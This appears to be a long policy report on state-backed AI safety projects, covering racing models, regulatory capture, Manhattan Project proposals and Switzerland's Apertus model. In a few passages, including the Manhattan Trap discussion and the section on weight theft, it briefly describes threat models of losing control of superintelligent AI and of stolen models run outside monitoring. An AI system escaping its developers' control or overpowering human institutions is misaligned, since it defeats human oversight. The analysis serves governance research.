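# Government-Sanctioned AI Safety Projects: Effects on State Incentives, Regulation and Regulatory Capture

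## What counts as a government-sanctioned AI safety project

A government-sanctioned AI safety project is any effort to make advanced AI safe that a state runs, funds, commissions or formally endorses. Examples range from a grant to a university laboratory to a national programme that takes over the building of the most capable systems. Most of the work concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Much of the debate is about future artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work. Private companies build most frontier models, so a state that wants to affect their safety must either influence those companies or replace them. Both approaches change the incentives of companies, officials and foreign governments.

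A government-sanctioned AI safety project must have state backing and include safety among its aims. A consortium of companies that writes safety guidelines without state backing does not qualify, nor does a state programme whose only aim is to build powerful AI before a rival does. Programmes with mixed aims are harder to classify. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises the US Congress, called for a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to race to AGI. Such a programme would qualify only to the extent that safety was among its aims, and those aims could change after its founding.

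### Forms of involvement, from least to most state control

The least involved form of government sanction is funding. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) describes a proposal of this kind from the legal scholar John McGinnis, who wanted government to fund research projects intended to create safe AGI and to leave AGI development unregulated. The state decides which projects to fund and how much to give them, and no company has to change its conduct. Choosing projects is difficult because money for safe AGI may also speed up progress towards AGI in general, and Sotala and Yampolskiy point out that nobody knows with confidence which kinds of progress to speed up and which to slow down.

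A government testing institute checks companies' models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyber-attacks or biological weapons. One example is Britain's AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests that regulators might eventually use these test results to decide whether a company may release a model. An institute without that kind of power can inform and advise but cannot block a release.

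In a voluntary accord, companies promise to follow certain practices and a government publicly endorses the promise. In September 2026, the Associated Press reported that leading technology firms had agreed to police themselves under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The ranking by degree of control is rough here, since a legally unenforceable promise may constrain a company less than a testing institute with access to its models.

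Public-private partnerships go further, because the state helps build the AI. Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, proposes one between the United States, its allies and the companies. It would start with a pilot and later absorb the remaining frontier projects. He argues for it partly on the basis of cost. He expects that by 2030 a developer could train a model with 10,000 times the computing power behind GPT-4, in a data centre that draws five gigawatts, after a cumulative investment of hundreds of billions of dollars, which only the richest companies and states could afford alone.

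The most extreme case is a centralised, state-led AGI project. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) examines a scenario in which the US government takes direct control of AGI development. The government might not need outright nationalisation, because the Defense Production Act lets the executive compel companies to accept national defence contracts and lets the president control the distribution of materials and services. Using the Act to monopolise the necessary computing power would in effect ban frontier training everywhere else. Hastings-Woodhouse adds that lawyers and officials might contest such a broad reading of the Act, especially without the approval of Congress or the courts.

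### Safety and security

Safety means preventing an AI system from causing serious harm, including harm its developers did not intend. Security means protecting a state, its systems and its technology from adversaries. Governments often pursue both through the same office, which makes sense for some dangers.

Theft of a dangerous model is one of them. Training produces a large file of numbers, the model's weights, and anyone who copies the file can run the model without its developer's monitoring. If the model can help someone design a pathogen, the theft is both a loss of national technology and a danger to the public. The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, sorts defences against such theft into five levels. In September 2024 Belfield wrote that no company met the third, at which a developer could probably stop criminal syndicates and disloyal insiders. Hastings-Woodhouse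 cites RAND's finding that companies may be unable to stop a determined foreign state without government help. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), which argues that present arrangements cannot continue, says the Chinese Communist Party has "almost certainly" penetrated every American frontier laboratory already. That claim is much stronger than RAND's, and the case for state help with security does not depend on it.

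Keeping an AI model secret from adversaries can conflict with making it safe. Suppose that engineers in a classified project find that their model behaves well in tests but badly outside them. Researchers elsewhere might recognise the fault or know a remedy, but the engineers are not allowed to describe it to them, because doing so would also reveal to rivals how the model works. Ordinary testing creates a milder form of this conflict. Independent evaluators need access to a model, perhaps even to its weights, as Belfield notes, but each additional holder of the weights gives a thief another target.

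### What involvement can change

A state's involvement can change the incentives of companies and other states, what officials know and fear, and who has access to the people who make the rules.

The case for changing companies' payoffs begins with externalities, which are costs or benefits that fall on people other than those who make the decision. Much of the harm from an unsafe model would fall on people outside the company that built it. In a hypothetical case, another month of testing would cost a developer $50 million and avert $400 million of expected harm, of which only $20 million would fall on the developer. Society would gain $350 million from the test, but the developer would lose $30 million, so if it considers only its own finances, it will release the model without the extra testing. A government can correct this by paying for the test, requiring it, or making the company liable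 for all the harm.

Liability may still not be enough if the company is in a race, where being first is worth so much that competitors give up safety for speed. If the same month of delay also cuts the developer's chance of winning a $5 billion market by ten percentage points, it costs the developer another $500 million, even though the market would just go to a rival. Even a developer that had to pay for the whole $400 million of harm would then skip the test. A rule that delays every competitor equally removes most of this extra cost, while a government contract reserved for whoever finishes first adds to it. Government involvement can therefore strengthen or weaken the incentive to test, depending on the details of the arrangement. Belfield would use control over supply, with governments letting a company accumulate large numbers of advanced AI chips only if it submitted to oversight.

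Foreign governments also respond to what a project seems likely to give its owner, whatever its stated purpose. A national effort that its sponsors describe as protective may look from abroad like a bid for military advantage. Sotala and Yampolskiy warn that limits on research in one country might also give others a reason to hurry, if the first country to develop AGI would gain an immense advantage.

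Officials act on the information that reaches them. Belfield writes that, until recently, governments learned of a new frontier model only when its developer announced it or chose to notify them. A 2023 US executive order required companies to report plans to train models using more than a set amount of computing power and to share the results of certain safety tests. Hastings-Woodhouse observes that the order never required companies to run particular tests, so officials learned only what the companies had decided to look for. A new administration revoked the order in January 2025. Fear or a striking demonstration can prompt governments to act before they have this kind of information. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) describes how South Korea and Japan rushed into public investment programmes for their own industries after the victory of AlphaGo, a program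 that plays the board game Go, and after China's moves in AI.

Belfield reckons that frontier governance can concentrate on the five to ten biggest companies in the world. That makes oversight practicable, but it also means that those few companies will have regular access to the same officials and will supply much of the expertise on which rules depend. An incumbent, a company already established in a market when new rules are made, may use this position to seek rents, which are income earned through protection from competition rather than through better or cheaper products. If a licence costs $30 million a year, for instance, a large developer may be glad to pay it because a smaller rival cannot. Regulatory capture occurs when regulation is steered towards the interests of the regulated industry and away from those of the public. The test for capture is whom the resulting rule serves. Lobbying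 alone does not prove it, since a company may press for a rule that is also good for everyone else.

### The early debate

Several of these concerns were in print by 2015, before governments had policies aimed at AGI. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked whether states would notice that AI far beyond human ability was approaching. He thought intelligence agencies were not looking very hard, presumably because almost everyone considered the prospect remote. He expected agencies to start monitoring the researchers once prestigious scientists began to take the prospect seriously. Governments could then quickly nationalise any project that made enough progress, and might regulate or outlaw civilian work in sensitive areas.

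Carrigan (2023), in *Nick Bostrom's curiously exaggerated expectations of government regulation of AI*, quotes this passage and calls it politically naive, partly because Bostrom assumes that technology firms stand outside the national security infrastructure. Carrigan asserts that the firms have ties to it but doesn't document them. If he is right, it is misleading to describe the state as arriving late and taking charge, because the companies would already have relations with the officials who are supposed to control them.

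Bostrom also judged that a state could monitor the leading project fairly easily but would struggle to prevent work elsewhere, since AI research required only a personal computer. That premise now fits frontier models poorly. Belfield points out that they rely on huge, visible data centres and a supply chain in which many steps have only one to three companies. By comparison, each item on the control list of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a body of states that restricts nuclear exports, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Belfield concedes that AI development would become harder to monitor and restrict if better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, made giant data centres unnecessary.

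Sotala and Yampolskiy wrote their survey too early to take account of Bostrom's book, and they gave more space to regulation. One proposal they collected was a system of review boards, modelled on those that oversee medical and social research at universities. The boards would assess research that might lead to AGI and could impose anything from supervision to a complete ban, while encouraging work on safety. Richard Posner, an American judge and legal scholar, had suggested a federal board that could forbid projects that created an undue risk to human survival. Another author wanted a treaty requiring states to regulate or temporarily prohibit a line of research once a body of experts agreed that it gave reasonable cause for concern.

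Sotala and Yampolskiy reported serious objections to regulation. A single country that refused to cooperate might be enough to cause a catastrophe, and secret AGI work would be harder to detect than a nuclear weapons programme. Researchers who thought the danger overblown might follow the letter of the rules but ignore their purpose. Interest groups also shape legislation, and many established groups would have money at stake in either speeding AGI up or holding it back. Sotala and Yampolskiy nevertheless favoured regulation, though they cautioned that its best form remained unclear. They argued that states had brought many other technologies under international rules, and they considered an AGI arms race among the worst outcomes they could imagine.

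Three years later, Everitt and colleagues found that the disagreement was still open. One pair of authors wanted a global regulator, while others feared that regulation would limit the gains from AI, and one of these recommended more public money for safety research instead. Everitt and colleagues also reported risk researcher Seth Baum's warning that rules imposed from outside can backfire because researchers look for ways around them. Baum put more trust in measures that make researchers want to build safe systems, such as professional norms or pressure from customers, like car manufacturers, who need AI to be safe. Talk of an AI arms race between states was also growing, against the advice of the experts Everitt and colleagues surveyed.

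### The case for involvement and the case against

Optimists point to things a government can do that a company cannot. It can pay for protection that mostly benefits strangers, because it doesn't need to recover the cost from customers. It can also use emergency powers over industry or control of chips to compel compliance, and a competitor that would never slow down alone may accept a delay that binds everyone. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extinction risk from AI, compares several ways AI development could be governed. It lists central control over safeguards and the limited spread of dangerous models among the advantages of a US national project. It rates the risk of misuse as low under such a project and high if the government intervenes only lightly. Belfield thinks his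 allied partnership could be safer, more peaceful and more legitimate than a project run by large companies or by one state.

Pessimists doubt that a state would use these powers for safety. In the national project that Barnett and Scher describe, the US government races for control of AI. They rate the risk of war as high in this scenario and medium in the light-touch one, and the risk of losing control of the AI as high in both. Barnett and Scher favour an international halt, and their ratings are judgements rather than measurements. Officials may also misjudge what they are regulating. Sotala and Yampolskiy report the argument that no clear line divides AGI from narrower AI, so a rule could easily restrict harmless research and miss dangerous research. Companies and other interest groups will lobby over where to draw the line, and a government that has put its money and prestige into a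 project has its own reasons to continue it. Hastings-Woodhouse takes no side on whether the United States should centralise AGI development, but warns that a project run without enough caution and security could harm national security more than the status quo would.

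## How a public project changes what AI companies do

Although caution can make a company fall behind in a race, several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds limited evidence on how well these measures work over the long term. A public project changes a company's situation if it joins the race, replaces a competitor or merges several competitors into one. Researchers have built mathematical models of such races. The results follow from assumptions rather than data about companies, so their relevance depends on whether the assumptions are realistic.

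### The choice between speed and safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works without disaster, so a winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing one.

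Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team receives 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. When e is 0 the team does not care who wins, and when e is 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues then look for a Nash equilibrium, which is a set of choices that no team can improve on by changing its own choice alone. The simplest case is one in which nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. Each of the n teams then has the same chance of winning, 1/n. If one team reduces its safety level by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and a win is worth e × safety more to it than a rival's win. However, the cut also makes its AI more dangerous in the cases where it would have won anyway, which costs it ε/n. In equilibrium the gain equals the cost, so:

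safety = μ / (e × n)

If μ/(e × n) is 1 or more, the teams choose complete safety. Otherwise the risk of disaster is 1 − μ/(e × n), which rises with the number of teams (n) and enmity (e). The risk falls as μ rises, because capability then affects the result more and cutting corners affects it less.

Information about capabilities makes the race more dangerous. With μ = 2 and e = 1, two teams choose complete safety if they know nothing about capabilities. The risk of disaster is 33% if each team knows its own capability and 42% if everyone's capability is public, because a leader that sees a close rival cuts its precautions to stay ahead. With five teams, the risk is 60% if they know nothing about capabilities and about 67% in the other two cases. Halving the enmity between five teams that know nothing about capabilities reduces the risk from 60% to 20%.

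In most cases, a government that launches another project makes the race more dangerous. Armstrong and colleagues prefer to encourage groups to merge, and they also suggest joint projects and shared discoveries to reduce enmity between teams. There is an exception when each team knows only its own capability, because then mainly the weak teams take risks. If capability also matters enough, extra teams can make the race safer by making a weak team less likely to win.

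Their finding that public information can make the race more dangerous counts against public testing institutes, but it depends on the assumption that the slightest lead guarantees victory. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), a preliminary draft, assumes instead that a lead improves a player's odds but does not settle the race. Public information still leads closely matched players to cut corners, but players who learn that they are far apart compete less. When luck matters enough, the second effect is larger and public information makes the race safer.

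Emery and colleagues also consider the case where the loser's AI can cause harm. Risk rises as overall safety depends more on the loser, because players who are behind take fewer precautions and everyone is tempted to rely on the precautions of others. Even if a careful public project won the race, the public would then still be exposed to the losing companies' systems.

### How the number of companies affects risk

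*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) adds market structure to this kind of model. The full text is generally available only to subscribers. The public abstract, a seminar abstract and a University of Chicago article report the results without the equations.

Each firm in the model divides scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed improves its chance of reaching AGI first, while safety lowers the risk of "doom", or existential catastrophe, but slows the firm down. The seminar abstract for *Existential Risk and the AGI Race* (Dziuda and Bueno de Mesquita, 2026) gives further assumptions. Firms finish at random times, so a slow firm can win by luck. The probability of catastrophe depends on the ratio of speed to safety at whichever firm finishes first. A catastrophe imposes a large loss on every firm; otherwise, the winner takes a prize.

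When more firms share a fixed pool of resources, each has less to spend and less influence over who wins, which weakens its reason to race. But a firm's recklessness only matters if it wins, and a firm with many rivals seldom wins, so it also has less reason to be careful. Overall, firms put a larger share of their resources into speed. In a hypothetical case, two firms with 50 units each might spend 40% on speed, or 40 units in total, while five firms with 20 units each might spend 60%, or 60 units in total. Each of the five firms is slower than either of the two, but AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

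*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), an earlier paper by one of the same authors, reached a different conclusion about the number of competitors. It models players who compete through an unsafe activity that threatens them all if it passes an unknown threshold. In that model, the danger arises when there are at least two competitors, and adding more makes the players less reckless. A government that wants fewer AI companies is therefore relying on a particular account of how they compete.

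Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that achieving AGI has a positive expected payoff only if the number of firms is below a critical level, and that firms race even when there are more. Dziuda explains in UChicago Harris (2026) that a firm suffers from a catastrophe whether or not it is in the market, so it may as well take part and hope to win. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes a similar argument, which implies that even a larger catastrophe would not deter the racers, because the loss appears in every player's payoff and cancels out when each decides when to deploy.

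Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but the effect on the risk of doom at arrival depends on the same critical market size. Extra resources lower that risk when there are fewer firms than the cutoff and raise it when there are more. UChicago Harris reports that extra resources may improve safety when there are few firms, since they can then spend more on safety as well as on capability. One possible explanation is that a firm has more reason to protect a valuable prize within its reach. A public grant of computing power could therefore make a concentrated industry safer and a crowded one more dangerous, and a limit on chips could do the reverse. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain.

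Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues conclude that "cautious public entry" can improve welfare in some environments, though the abstract does not specify which. According to UChicago Harris, a government project designed to put safety before speed would offer a safer route to AGI and encourage private competitors to be more careful. Competitors should also slow down, according to the article, if one company convincingly commits to going slower. In both cases, rivals have to believe that the caution will last.

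### A worked example

A small example, which is this report's own illustration, shows why it matters whether a public project replaces a company or joins the existing ones. Each of two firms splits one unit of effort between speed, s, and safety, 1 − s. A firm's chance of winning is its share of the total speed, and its chance of causing a disaster if it wins equals its speed. A safe win pays 1 and every other outcome pays 0. If the combined speed of a firm's rivals is R, its expected payoff is:

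U = s(1 − s) / (s + R)

The firm does best where the derivative of this payoff with respect to s is zero:

s² + 2Rs − R = 0, so s = √(R² + R) − R

This best speed rises with R, so a firm goes faster when its rivals do. With two identical firms, R equals s, so 3s² = s and each firm chooses a speed of 1/3. The risk of disaster is then 0.33.

Now suppose a public project with a fixed speed of 0.1 replaces one of the firms. The remaining firm faces R = 0.1 and slows to √0.11 − 0.1 = 0.23. It wins 70% of the time and the project wins 30%, so the risk is 0.70 × 0.23 + 0.30 × 0.10 = 0.19.

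If the project joins both firms instead, each firm faces the other firm and the project. Writing g for the project's speed, R = s + g, and the condition becomes:

3s² + (2g − 1)s − g = 0

The firms speed up to 0.36 when g = 0.1 and to 0.42 when g = 0.6. The table also shows the result if the third racer is an ordinary company.

| Racers | Speed of each firm | Project's chance of winning | Risk of disaster |
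|---|---|---|---|
| Two firms | 0.33 | none | 0.33 |
| One firm and a project at 0.1 | 0.23 | 30% | 0.19 |
| Two firms and a project at 0.1 | 0.36 | 12% | 0.33 |
| Two firms and a project at 0.6 | 0.42 | 42% | 0.49 |
| Three firms | 0.40 | none | 0.40 |

Adding the slow project barely improves safety, because the companies speed up and cancel most of the benefit of its occasional wins. An added project lowers the risk only if its speed is below about 0.16, and then by less than one percentage point. The large improvement in the replacement case comes from having one fewer company in the race. The example exaggerates this improvement because it doesn't penalize delay and a company with no rivals would slow almost to a halt.

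The replacement case agrees with the response that UChicago Harris describes, in which a cautious project makes its rivals more careful. The case with an added project does not. A likely reason is that the example ignores the harm a firm suffers when someone else causes a disaster. Suppose that any disaster also costs every firm an amount L. With Q for the sum of the rivals' squared speeds, the payoff becomes:

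U = [s(1 − s) − L(s² + Q)] / (s + R)

At the firm's best speed, its expected payoff is U = 1 − 2(1 + L)s, so anything that raises that payoff makes the firm slow down. Suppose L = 3 and there are four firms. Each chooses a speed of 0.158 and expects to lose 0.26, mostly because of disasters that the others might cause. If a public project joins the race at speed 0.05, it raises the firms' expected payoff because it is much safer than they are. They slow very slightly, to 0.156, and the risk of disaster falls from 0.158 to 0.148. With only two firms, each expects to gain from the race, and the same project lowers their expected payoff, so they speed up from 0.111 to 0.120.

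In this version, a cautious newcomer makes the race less intense when many firms are competing and expect to lose from it, but more intense when there are two firms that expect to profit. This fits the claim that public entry helps only in some environments. The conditions in the 2026 paper may differ, partly because its firms draw on a shared pool of resources that a public project might reduce.

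### Whether a state can commit to caution

The example assumes the project stays at its chosen speed whatever its rivals do. A profit-seeking company would find this difficult. In the original two-firm race, a company that could commit to a speed in advance would choose 0.28. Its rival would slow to 0.32, and both would do a little better than before. Committing to 0.1 would reduce the company's expected payoff from 0.33 to 0.27. A state might accept this loss because it also counts the harm the public avoids. This is the best argument for giving the slow role to a public body.

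States do not always behave this way once a project is under way, especially when they fear another state. Emery and colleagues recall that the Manhattan Project physicist Edward Teller feared a nuclear reaction might ignite the atmosphere, and privately urged the US government to delay for more calculations and tests. The team showed that ignition was improbable, but Teller and his colleagues remained worried until after the first test. Emery and colleagues attribute the preference for speed partly to uncertainty about Germany's progress. They also cite Daniel Ellsberg's observation that the project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose the war. An AI project could also put speed ahead of caution if a new government wanted quicker results or a foreign competitor seemed to be catching up.

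Even a state that kept its promise would need to prove it. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both indicated they would favour a pause if every competitor paused too. Amodei added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes this exchange and models the problem. In the model, two firms advance a technology until they choose to stop for good, and the danger ends only when both have stopped. Once the risk is high enough, each firm would like to stop if the other does.

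If the firms see each other's decisions immediately, they stop after a limited distance. If they learn of a stop only after a long delay, stopping alone is unattractive and they may race until disaster occurs. When each firm thinks it likely enough that its rival will never stop, every equilibrium ends in disaster. Faster detection usually helps, but it can also tempt a firm to wait for proof that its rival has stopped before stopping itself.

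Companies would therefore follow a public project's example only if they could check its pace, perhaps through outside inspections of its data centres. Such inspections would be hard to reconcile with the secrecy of a national security programme. Speed caps, which Dziuda and Bueno de Mesquita consider alongside government-owned firms, also need inspection, but they apply to everyone. In the worked example, capping both firms' speed at 0.2 would reduce the risk to 0.2 without a public project. It would also raise each firm's expected payoff from 0.33 to 0.40, which is one reason companies might ask for regulation.

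### Whether a slow project would matter

Companies have little reason to respond to a project that cannot win. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a project that insists on complete safety beats a team with a safety level of 0.5 only if its capability is more than 0.5 higher. A government could try to buy such a lead. The worked example gives every racer the same effort, so more speed always means less safety, but a rich project could have more of both. If it had four units of effort and put 0.4 into speed and 3.6 into safety, it would have the same ratio of speed to safety as the slow project, so its chance of disaster can stay at 0.1 while it moves four times as fast. If it joined a race between two firms, it would win a third of the time and lower the risk of disaster to 0.30, even though the firms would increase their speed to 0.40.

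This is only a modest improvement for a project with four times the resources of each competitor. Such a project would be extremely expensive at the frontier, based on Belfield's cost estimates. The effect would be larger if the project took over an existing company, or if the government diverted chips from companies to the project.

The project would also need researchers, and some of the best candidates already work on safety inside AI companies. Suppose that losing these people makes each company 10% more likely to cause a disaster at any given speed, in the case of two firms and a project at speed 0.1. If the companies keep the same pace, the overall risk rises from 0.33 to 0.36, and the public would have been better off without the project. If they notice the problem and slow down, the risk stays near 0.33. The 10% figure is arbitrary, but the example shows that a small loss of expertise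 can outweigh the benefit of a slow project. A project that trained new researchers or published its safety methods for companies to use would be more likely to do good.

A public project that publishes its experience could also affect when companies deploy AI. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that the advantage of being first can lead companies to deploy too early, especially when their technologies are similar. But companies may also hold back to learn from a rival's experiments. If a public project deployed its systems first and reported what went wrong, some companies might prefer to wait. That depends on the project being close enough to the frontier for its mistakes to be relevant to them.

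### Switzerland's public AI effort

UChicago Harris says that Switzerland is advancing a model similar to the cautious public project in the 2026 paper. Switzerland has a substantial public AI effort but is not competing in the race to AGI. Its two federal institutes of technology, ETH Zurich and EPFL, developed a language model called Apertus with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) and released it in September 2025 with open weights, training data and code. In EPFL's *Apertus*, Martin Jaggi, one of the project's leaders, described the aim as a blueprint for "trustworthy, sovereign, and inclusive" AI. These aims overlap with safety, but they concern openness and independence from foreign suppliers more than preventing catastrophe.

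When version 1.5 came out in July 2026, Imanol Schlag, another of the project's leaders, said in CSCS (2026) that Apertus was "not about competing with frontier models from private companies". The new version can process images and audio as well as text, and reasons and follows instructions better than its predecessor.

In Swissinfo's *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*, Federico Magnolfi estimates that Apertus was about two years behind the best American models when it first appeared. Magnolfi works for Artificialy, a Swiss company that uses Apertus extensively, so he has no obvious reason to belittle it. His colleague Damiano Binaghi says that version 1.5 has improved considerably but still trails other downloadable models at tasks with several steps. Swissinfo reports that in the Apertus team's own published tests, the original large model remains well behind downloadable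 models of similar size, particularly in programming, mathematics and reasoning. The Swiss AI Initiative nevertheless calls Apertus competitive with top open models of equivalent scale.

The project is also much smaller than a frontier competitor's. The technical report, *Apertus* (2025), reports that training the largest model took 6.74 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. The team estimates that 4,096 processors could do this in about 90 days once everything was set up. At the assumed 560 watts each, the processors would draw about 2.3 megawatts. Belfield's five-gigawatt data centre would draw roughly 2,000 times as much. Version 1.5 started from the earlier models, and the training runs logged in *Apertus 1.5* (2026) used about 2 million processor-hours, compared with around 6 million for the main run of the original.

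In the worked example, a project this far behind would have a speed close to zero, and the companies would stay at 1/3, as if it did not exist. Apertus therefore does not test whether cautious public entry slows a race. Its effects on companies are more ordinary. Customers who switch to Apertus no longer depend on a commercial supplier. Swissinfo reports that the canton of Ticino is moving the automated translation of its administrative documents to Apertus, partly because its migration office handles personal documents. Other developers can also study and reuse everything in the model, and AI Singapore has adapted it for Southeast Asian languages.

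The developers of Apertus plan to release version 2.0 in 2027. Catching up with the best models would take new rounds of training, more computing capacity and more investment. The project already uses a significant share of the available public computing power, and its community lead, Oleg Lavrovsky, acknowledges debate about how to allocate that power.

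## How one state's project changes what other states do

Unlike companies under one government, states have no higher authority they can ask for a rule that binds both them and their rivals. Each state has to guess what the others intend and prepare to be wrong, so a project that one country launches for protection can change the behavior of countries that know little about it.

### How a safety project comes to look like a threat

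In international relations, a security dilemma arises when one state's efforts to protect itself make other states feel less safe, and their reaction leaves the first state worse off. Suppose a government moves frontier AI development into a national project and says it wants to prevent an accident. Foreign intelligence services will notice the chip purchases, the new power lines and the well-known researchers changing jobs. They will learn much less about the project's aims, because a data centre training a safe model looks the same from a satellite as one training a model for cyber-attacks. The announcement will do little to reassure other states, since a government that wanted dominance would probably say the same thing.

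Underestimating the threat from such a project can do a rival state more harm than overestimating it. In a hypothetical case, a rival programme costs 10 units and would prevent a loss of 100 if the foreign project turned out to be a bid for dominance. The programme is worth its cost whenever the chance of such a bid exceeds 10%, so even officials who are 80% sure that the project is harmless would go ahead. They might also relax rules that slow their own companies, or spend more on espionage. The government running the original project takes these moves as proof that it was right to worry and gives the project more money and secrecy, which makes it look more threatening to other states.

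A rival's progress in AI is unusually hard to judge. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that assessments of its capabilities are imprecise. Two governments could look at the same evidence and disagree about who is ahead. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that the civilian and military uses of AI are often functionally identical, so monitoring would have to reach into a state's military and economic secrets. Karl Mueller stresses in the same collection that leaders act on what they believe about a technology. A government that feared its rival was about to build an AI that could disarm a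 nuclear power might attack first, even if no AI could do that.

It is unclear how far this spiral has gone between the United States and China. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing to superintelligence, at least judging by its public statements and actions, and they see less secrecy and less control of technology than in the nuclear arms race. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that people and organisations associated with the United States created almost all of the narrative that China is racing. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies with an interest in that narrative. However, public conduct is weak evidence of what a state does in secret. Rendall and colleagues also warn that China may feel compelled to race if the narrative takes hold.

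### The 2024 call for a Manhattan Project

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission's top recommendation was a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, a goal that foreign governments could hardly misread. But the Commission can only advise, so a Chinese official would still have had to judge whether the idea was likely to become policy.

American policy has since moved partly in that direction. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025) cites new export controls on chips and models, President Biden's order to speed up AI infrastructure, and President Trump's support for Stargate, a private data-centre venture. Stargate's investors promised between $100 billion and $500 billion, while the Manhattan Project cost about $30 billion in today's money. In November 2025 Trump launched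 the Genesis Mission, a Department of Energy programme, with an executive order that compared it to the Manhattan Project. But its stated purpose was to speed up scientific research with AI, and private companies still build America's frontier models. Rendall and colleagues note that Washington has repeatedly loosened its chip controls, for instance by letting Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which a government that was consistently racing would be unlikely to do.

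### Whether a race would defeat its own purpose

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a state that raced in this way would undermine its own security. The AI Frontiers article summarizes their case. Advocates of a race expect superintelligence, AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks, to give its owner a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman accept that premise and examine what else would follow from it.

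If the premise is true, China would have good reason to see an American project as a threat to its existence, because superintelligence might neutralise its nuclear deterrent. It might respond with cyber-attacks or limited strikes on data centres and chip factories. The project would be hard to hide because its energy use and its researchers' movements would reveal it. The United States would also have to keep control of a system more powerful than national armies. To stay ahead of every other frontier model, it might let AI automate AI research, which would leave very little time to develop methods of control. Finally, whoever controlled the system could overpower Congress, the courts and the army. As an illustration, a state that had a 70% chance of avoiding each of these three dangers independently would have only a 34% chance of avoiding them all.

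Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which both prefer mutual restraint and each races only if it believes the other is racing. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by racing no matter what the other does.

The danger of war is the least certain part of this argument. In the RAND collection, James Fearon argues that AGI would not end mutual nuclear vulnerability, because a defender could use decoys, randomisation and other delivery systems. If he is right, a state would gain less by winning the race, and its rivals would have less reason to attack. Rendall and colleagues also doubt that a government would fight a nuclear-armed state over research that still sounds like science fiction. They think an attack would become more likely if the rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. Even without an attack, the dangers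 of losing control of AI and of concentrating power at home would remain.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, drew the opposite conclusion in 2024, writing that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver" because the leader could use part of it for extra safety work at the most dangerous stage. He argued that the United States could then use its strong position to oversee an international safety regime. Rendall and colleagues object that he assumes China would neither attack beforehand nor resist the regime in a way that did unacceptable harm. They say he also assumes that an American government with a lead would use it for safety, and they see little sign of that in the current administration.

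Whether a crash programme lengthens a state's lead depends on how much its rival speeds up in response. Suppose the United States would reach AGI in 24 months and China in 36, a lead of 12 months. A crash programme brings the American date forward to 18 months. If China cannot speed up, the lead grows to 18 months, which leaves more time for safety work. If China responds with its own programme and gets there in 24 months, the lead shrinks to six months and both countries have less time to prepare. Advocates of racing therefore need export controls or some other way to hold the rival back. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that China was probably "many years behind" in chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He was defending the administration's chip policy, so he had an interest in saying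 this.

In the RAND collection, Sarah Kreps makes a different case for speed. She sees the main danger as a long period before AGI when states cannot tell what their rivals have, and suggests that a faster, more transparent race could be more stable. Miles Brundage in effect disagrees, arguing that speed is itself the danger because competitors already cut corners on safety and security. A secret national programme would raise both concerns, since it would move fast and leave rivals unsure what it had achieved.

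### Why a shared catastrophe may not deter anyone

A state might accept every warning about AGI and still deploy it early. Tan (2025), in *The Suicide Region*, tries to explain why. Standard investment theory predicts that great uncertainty makes waiting attractive, yet the United States and China are speeding up. In Tan's model, two states compete to deploy an AGI worth V. Deployment costs I, and the AGI is safe with probability π. If it is unsafe, both states suffer a loss of D. The state that moves second receives a share, S, of the value of a safe AGI. The payoffs are:

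Going first = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Following = SπV − (1 − π)D

As in the similar argument about companies, the expected catastrophe, (1 − π)D, appears in both payoffs and cancels out:

Advantage of going first = (1 − 2S)πV − I

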